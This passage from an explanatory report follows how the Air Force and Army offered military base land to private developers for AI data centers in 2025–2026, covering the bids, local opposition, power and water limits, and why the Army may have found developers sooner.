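Opposition was much stronger around Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, which lies in the New Jersey Pinelands, a protected forest region above a large aquifer. Nearby Pemberton Township banned data centers. Harry Harper, a township councilman, told the Pinelands Alliance that the town had been fighting warehouses and poorly planned developments for so long that a ban "just made sense". A petition for a statewide moratorium had more than 9,000 signatures by July 2026, according to *The pause that saved the pines* (2026), an opinion piece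 in The Jersey Vindicator. The piece also cites a poll in which 65 percent of New Jerseyans supported a ban until the state resolves its energy crisis. This campaign too was about data centers in general.

The state's Pinelands plan would make a large data center difficult to build off the base. Only two of its ten types of management area allow such intensive development, and towns must first change their zoning to permit it. As of April 2026, the only lots zoned for data centers were in Manchester Township. Where water is scarce, the plan also bars new wells that pump more than 50,000 gallons a day. Even Project Blue's air-cooled campus has permits for more than that. Instead of drilling a new well, a developer could use whatever remained of a town's existing water allocation.

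It is unclear whether those limits would bind a private tenant on the base, just as it is unclear how far Tucson's zoning reaches. The 193 acres that the DAF offered developers are on a base the military had already worked to shield from incompatible development nearby. The REPI Program's *Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon office that funds such work, reports that the military and its partners invested $45 million and protected 9,196 acres for this purpose from fiscal 2007 to 2022.

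## How developers responded, and the offers that followed

Companies had until 14 November 2025 to submit proposals for the five bases, but there is no public list of those that did. Defense Daily reported the department's answer to an industry question about the length of the lease, so at least one company was interested enough to ask. Defense News' *US Air Force to lease base land for private AI data centers* (2025) gave January 2026 as the expected date for the Air Force to choose one or more developers. The department's target for approving its selections was 12 January, but that date passed with no public sign of a choice.

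Seven weeks later, the assistant secretary responsible for Air Force bases updated Congress on them. In *Energy, Installations, and Environment Update*, Borders (2026) promised more commercial development through "long-term ground leases" but mentioned AI only as a reason for growing energy demand. He gave no news of the five-base offer.

### No proposals for Arnold

The first public result came on 1 June 2026, when Miller announced that AFCEC had told Arnold's leadership that "potential Enhanced Use Lease offerors" would not submit proposals for the base's parcels by the 29 May deadline. AFCEC had learned this from the companies in its "multi-installation source selection process".

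Companies that had already taken part in the selection were still only "potential" offerors in May, even though proposals had been due six months earlier. The process most likely had two stages. AFCEC probably used the November proposals to decide which companies to keep, then asked those companies for detailed proposals for particular bases by 29 May.

AFCEC could instead have extended the original deadline, but it does not seem to have done so publicly. An April 2026 copy of the Air Force notice on a procurement website shows it as closed on 14 November 2025 and lists no award. The notice also does not mention a second stage, only an evaluation of the proposals followed by negotiations with the potential lessees. However, the Air Force page for Edwards gave 14 November as the deadline for "this round", which allows for a second stage.

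The May deadline fell four and a half months after the date by which the Department of the Air Force had hoped to approve its selections. If the environmental review took as long as Terra-Gen's, a developer chosen in June 2026 could not sign a lease until mid-2028.

Neither Miller nor Sherrill's local newspaper report, *No AI Data Center at Arnold*, gave a reason for the companies' decision. The report described "months of speculation" about the project.

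Some residents had objected to the project. In *Protect Coffee County*, a 2026 online petition, Stein wrote that one of the proposed sites was directly beside a neighborhood, on an escarpment that feeds the county's main source of drinking water. Stein chairs the county's Democratic Party and was running for the state legislature. The county had passed a one-year moratorium on data centers, but he believed it could not apply to the base. He therefore asked the Air Force not to sign a lease until the developer made binding promises, including closed-loop cooling, a half-mile buffer around homes and a full environmental impact statement.

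His demand that on-site renewable power offset a quarter of the data center's energy use from the first day would have been very hard to meet. For a 100 MW data center running constantly, that would take roughly 100 MW of solar panels on at least 500 acres, and the DAF was offering only 274 acres at Arnold. But the Air Force had adopted none of his demands, and there is no evidence that they influenced the companies.

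The terms of the offer suggest other explanations, though these are guesses. Few companies could meet the DAF's experience requirement, and every developer had to find its own power and water, but these conditions applied at all five bases and so cannot explain why companies would avoid Arnold in particular. Power supply is a more plausible obstacle, because a bidder at Arnold would probably have needed the support of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that serves the region. Lack of space is a less convincing reason, because Arnold's land would hold about 220 MW, more than twice the minimum, at the density Davis-Monthan had in mind in March 2025.

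Companies were evidently still taking part in the offer in the spring of 2026, and they may have turned down Arnold because they preferred another base. Arnold's announcement is therefore not evidence that the whole offer failed.

### The other four bases

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a named bidder, a potential lessee, an environmental review or a signed lease at Edwards, Davis-Monthan or Robins, or of a cancellation. The status of Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst is unclear.

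The DAF could have chosen potential lessees without announcing them. Negotiations over land and power are commercially sensitive, and a company might not want to be named in a project that could still fall through. A signed lease would be harder to keep secret, because the environmental review has to come first. A full environmental impact statement normally begins with a public notice, so any project that needs one probably has no signed lease yet.

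The lack of reports is slightly stronger evidence in Tucson than elsewhere that no developer came forward. The Davis-Monthan offer met organized opposition there as soon as it became public, so a developer's arrival would probably have made the news. Kunichoff wrote in December 2026 that the local debate over data centers had moved during the year to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County, and did not list the base among them.

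DC Byte's *Davis-Monthan Air Force Data Center*, an undated entry in a market database, describes the project as being in an "early assessment phase". The entry refers to the March 2025 request for information and its 330 acres, so it evidently predates the October offer and doesn't reliably show the project's current status.

### The offer in Alaska

The DAF began looking for developers in Alaska before it had announced any result from the first five bases. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska* describes a request for information issued on 17 February 2026, with replies due by 13 March. The request covered Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. The department was also interested in related infrastructure, such as fuel storage, batteries and fiber.

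The Department of the Air Force issued a request for lease proposals on 10 April, four weeks after the replies were due. It offered about 4,700 acres in twelve parcels, according to the department's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. The parcels averaged about 390 acres, and the total was about 50% more than in the October offer. The department held an online event for companies on 23 April and scheduled a tour of each base for the following week.

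Alaska's original deadline was 29 May, the same day as Arnold's, but the two bases were in separate solicitations. Miller's announcement concerned only the five-base offer. By 13 May the DAF had moved the Alaska deadline to 29 June, according to its solicitation record, *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson*. This gave companies 80 days to prepare a proposal, compared with 30 for the first five bases. The extension may mean that few companies were interested, or that serious bidders had asked for more time.

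The department again wanted cash rent at or above fair market value. It was firmer than in October about its role as a customer, telling bidders that their plans "shall not include Government purchases" of computing or power. A developer could still negotiate a sale to the government later, but could not rely on that possibility to show that its proposal was viable.

The public description of the Alaska offer also does not mention the October minimums of 100 MW and $500 million or the right of first refusal on power, although the full solicitation may contain them. A lower minimum would make sense in Alaska, where the main grid is small and not connected to the rest of the country.

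Borders told Congress that federal grants were paying for grid upgrades at Elmendorf-Richardson and Eielson, and that Eielson would get a microreactor, a very small nuclear power plant. But a microreactor produces at most a few tens of megawatts, so it could not run a 100 MW data center even if the base used none of its output.

The result of the Alaska offer is unclear. In July 2026, the U.S. Space Force news page on data centers listed the February and April announcements but no selection. WHRO still called the Eielson site a "potential future data center" on 28 September. The site includes part of a military recreation area, and a local resident showed WHRO a favorite family spot that the project would take over.

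### The Army's data centers

The Army started later than the DAF but was the first to name developers. It requested proposals in December 2025, according to The Texas Tribune, and announced two conditional selections on 26 March 2026. The investment firm Carlyle won the right to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, won the same right for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

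Carlyle and CyrusOne did not have leases at that point and were, in the DAF's terms, potential lessees. The U.S. Army described the deal as "not yet final" and said the selections opened a period of exclusive negotiations. It nevertheless set early targets for first operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal 2029.

Army officials told reporters on 22 April that the Fort Bliss project would need 3,000 MW by 2029, which is more than the 2,900 MW that the local utility, El Paso Electric, can generate. The first phase would have about 100 MW of computing by late 2027.

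In April, however, the Army still had no definitive agreement with Carlyle and did not know whether El Paso Electric or an independent company would supply the power. It thought the power would most likely come from natural gas turbines. David Fitzgerald, the deputy undersecretary of the Army, promised that the project would be "water neutral", but it was unclear how the developer would replace the water it used.

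The 2027 target looks very optimistic. It left about 20 months to finish the negotiations, complete an environmental review, find a source of power and build the first phase. The environmental review for the Edwards solar plant alone took longer than that.

In November 2026, the Army offered land at nine more bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. The bases include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. Cook reported that the leases would last 25 years, half the length the DAF offered in 2025, with a possible extension.

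The biggest change was in the rules on power. The DAF had left on-site power optional in October 2025, but the Army wanted developers to build power plants along with their data centers. It would also consider a power plant alone. "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered," the Army wrote in its solicitation, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*.

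The Army also required backup power that starts within an hour of a grid failure and lasts at least 14 days. Cook wrote that the requirement applied to the leased site. Udinmwen (2026), in *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*, took it to mean that the developer must keep the whole base running, which would cost much more. If Udinmwen is right, the Army's terms resemble Davis-Monthan's seven-day backup plan of March 2025 more than the DAF's October offer.

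### Why the Army may have had more success

The new power rule came eight months after the Army found developers in March 2026, so it cannot explain the Army's success. The Army selected Carlyle without a settled source of power. Its position on power at Fort Bliss was much like the DAF's.

The size of the sites is a better explanation. Fort Bliss had 1,384 acres for a single project, while the largest parcel listed at Edwards was 567 acres. Carlyle's plan works out at about 2.2 MW per acre, and at that density even Arnold's 274 acres would hold nearly 600 MW. The DAF's parcels were big enough for a large data center but not for a 3-gigawatt campus. Fitzgerald said that the Army chose Fort Bliss for its unused land and El Paso's existing water and electricity infrastructure, though these may not have been Carlyle's reasons.

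The Army also wanted to use some of the computing. Carlyle would keep most of the capacity at Fort Bliss for its own business, and the military would have access to a more secure portion. The DAF, by contrast, told developers to expect no military business. A government customer could make a project easier to finance, but it is unclear how much the Army would buy or whether it had promised to buy anything.

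The DAF's experience requirement may have kept out some investors. Carlyle, which owns and finances infrastructure, might have struggled to show that it had itself built enough large AI data centers to qualify, though it could perhaps have bid with a partner that had. CyrusOne, a specialist developer, would have had a better chance of qualifying alone.

None of this is strong evidence. In the Army's announcement, executives from Carlyle, CyrusOne and their investors praised the project without mentioning the DAF's offer. Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army's general call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals, but these covered manufacturing and other projects as well as data centers. The gap between the two services may also be smaller than it looks if the DAF has chosen developers without naming them.

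In November 2026, the Army was also still seeking proposals for Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which The Texas Tribune had named in April as other potential locations for data centers. The bids due in January 2027 will show whether developers want those two sites on terms that require them to build a power plant.
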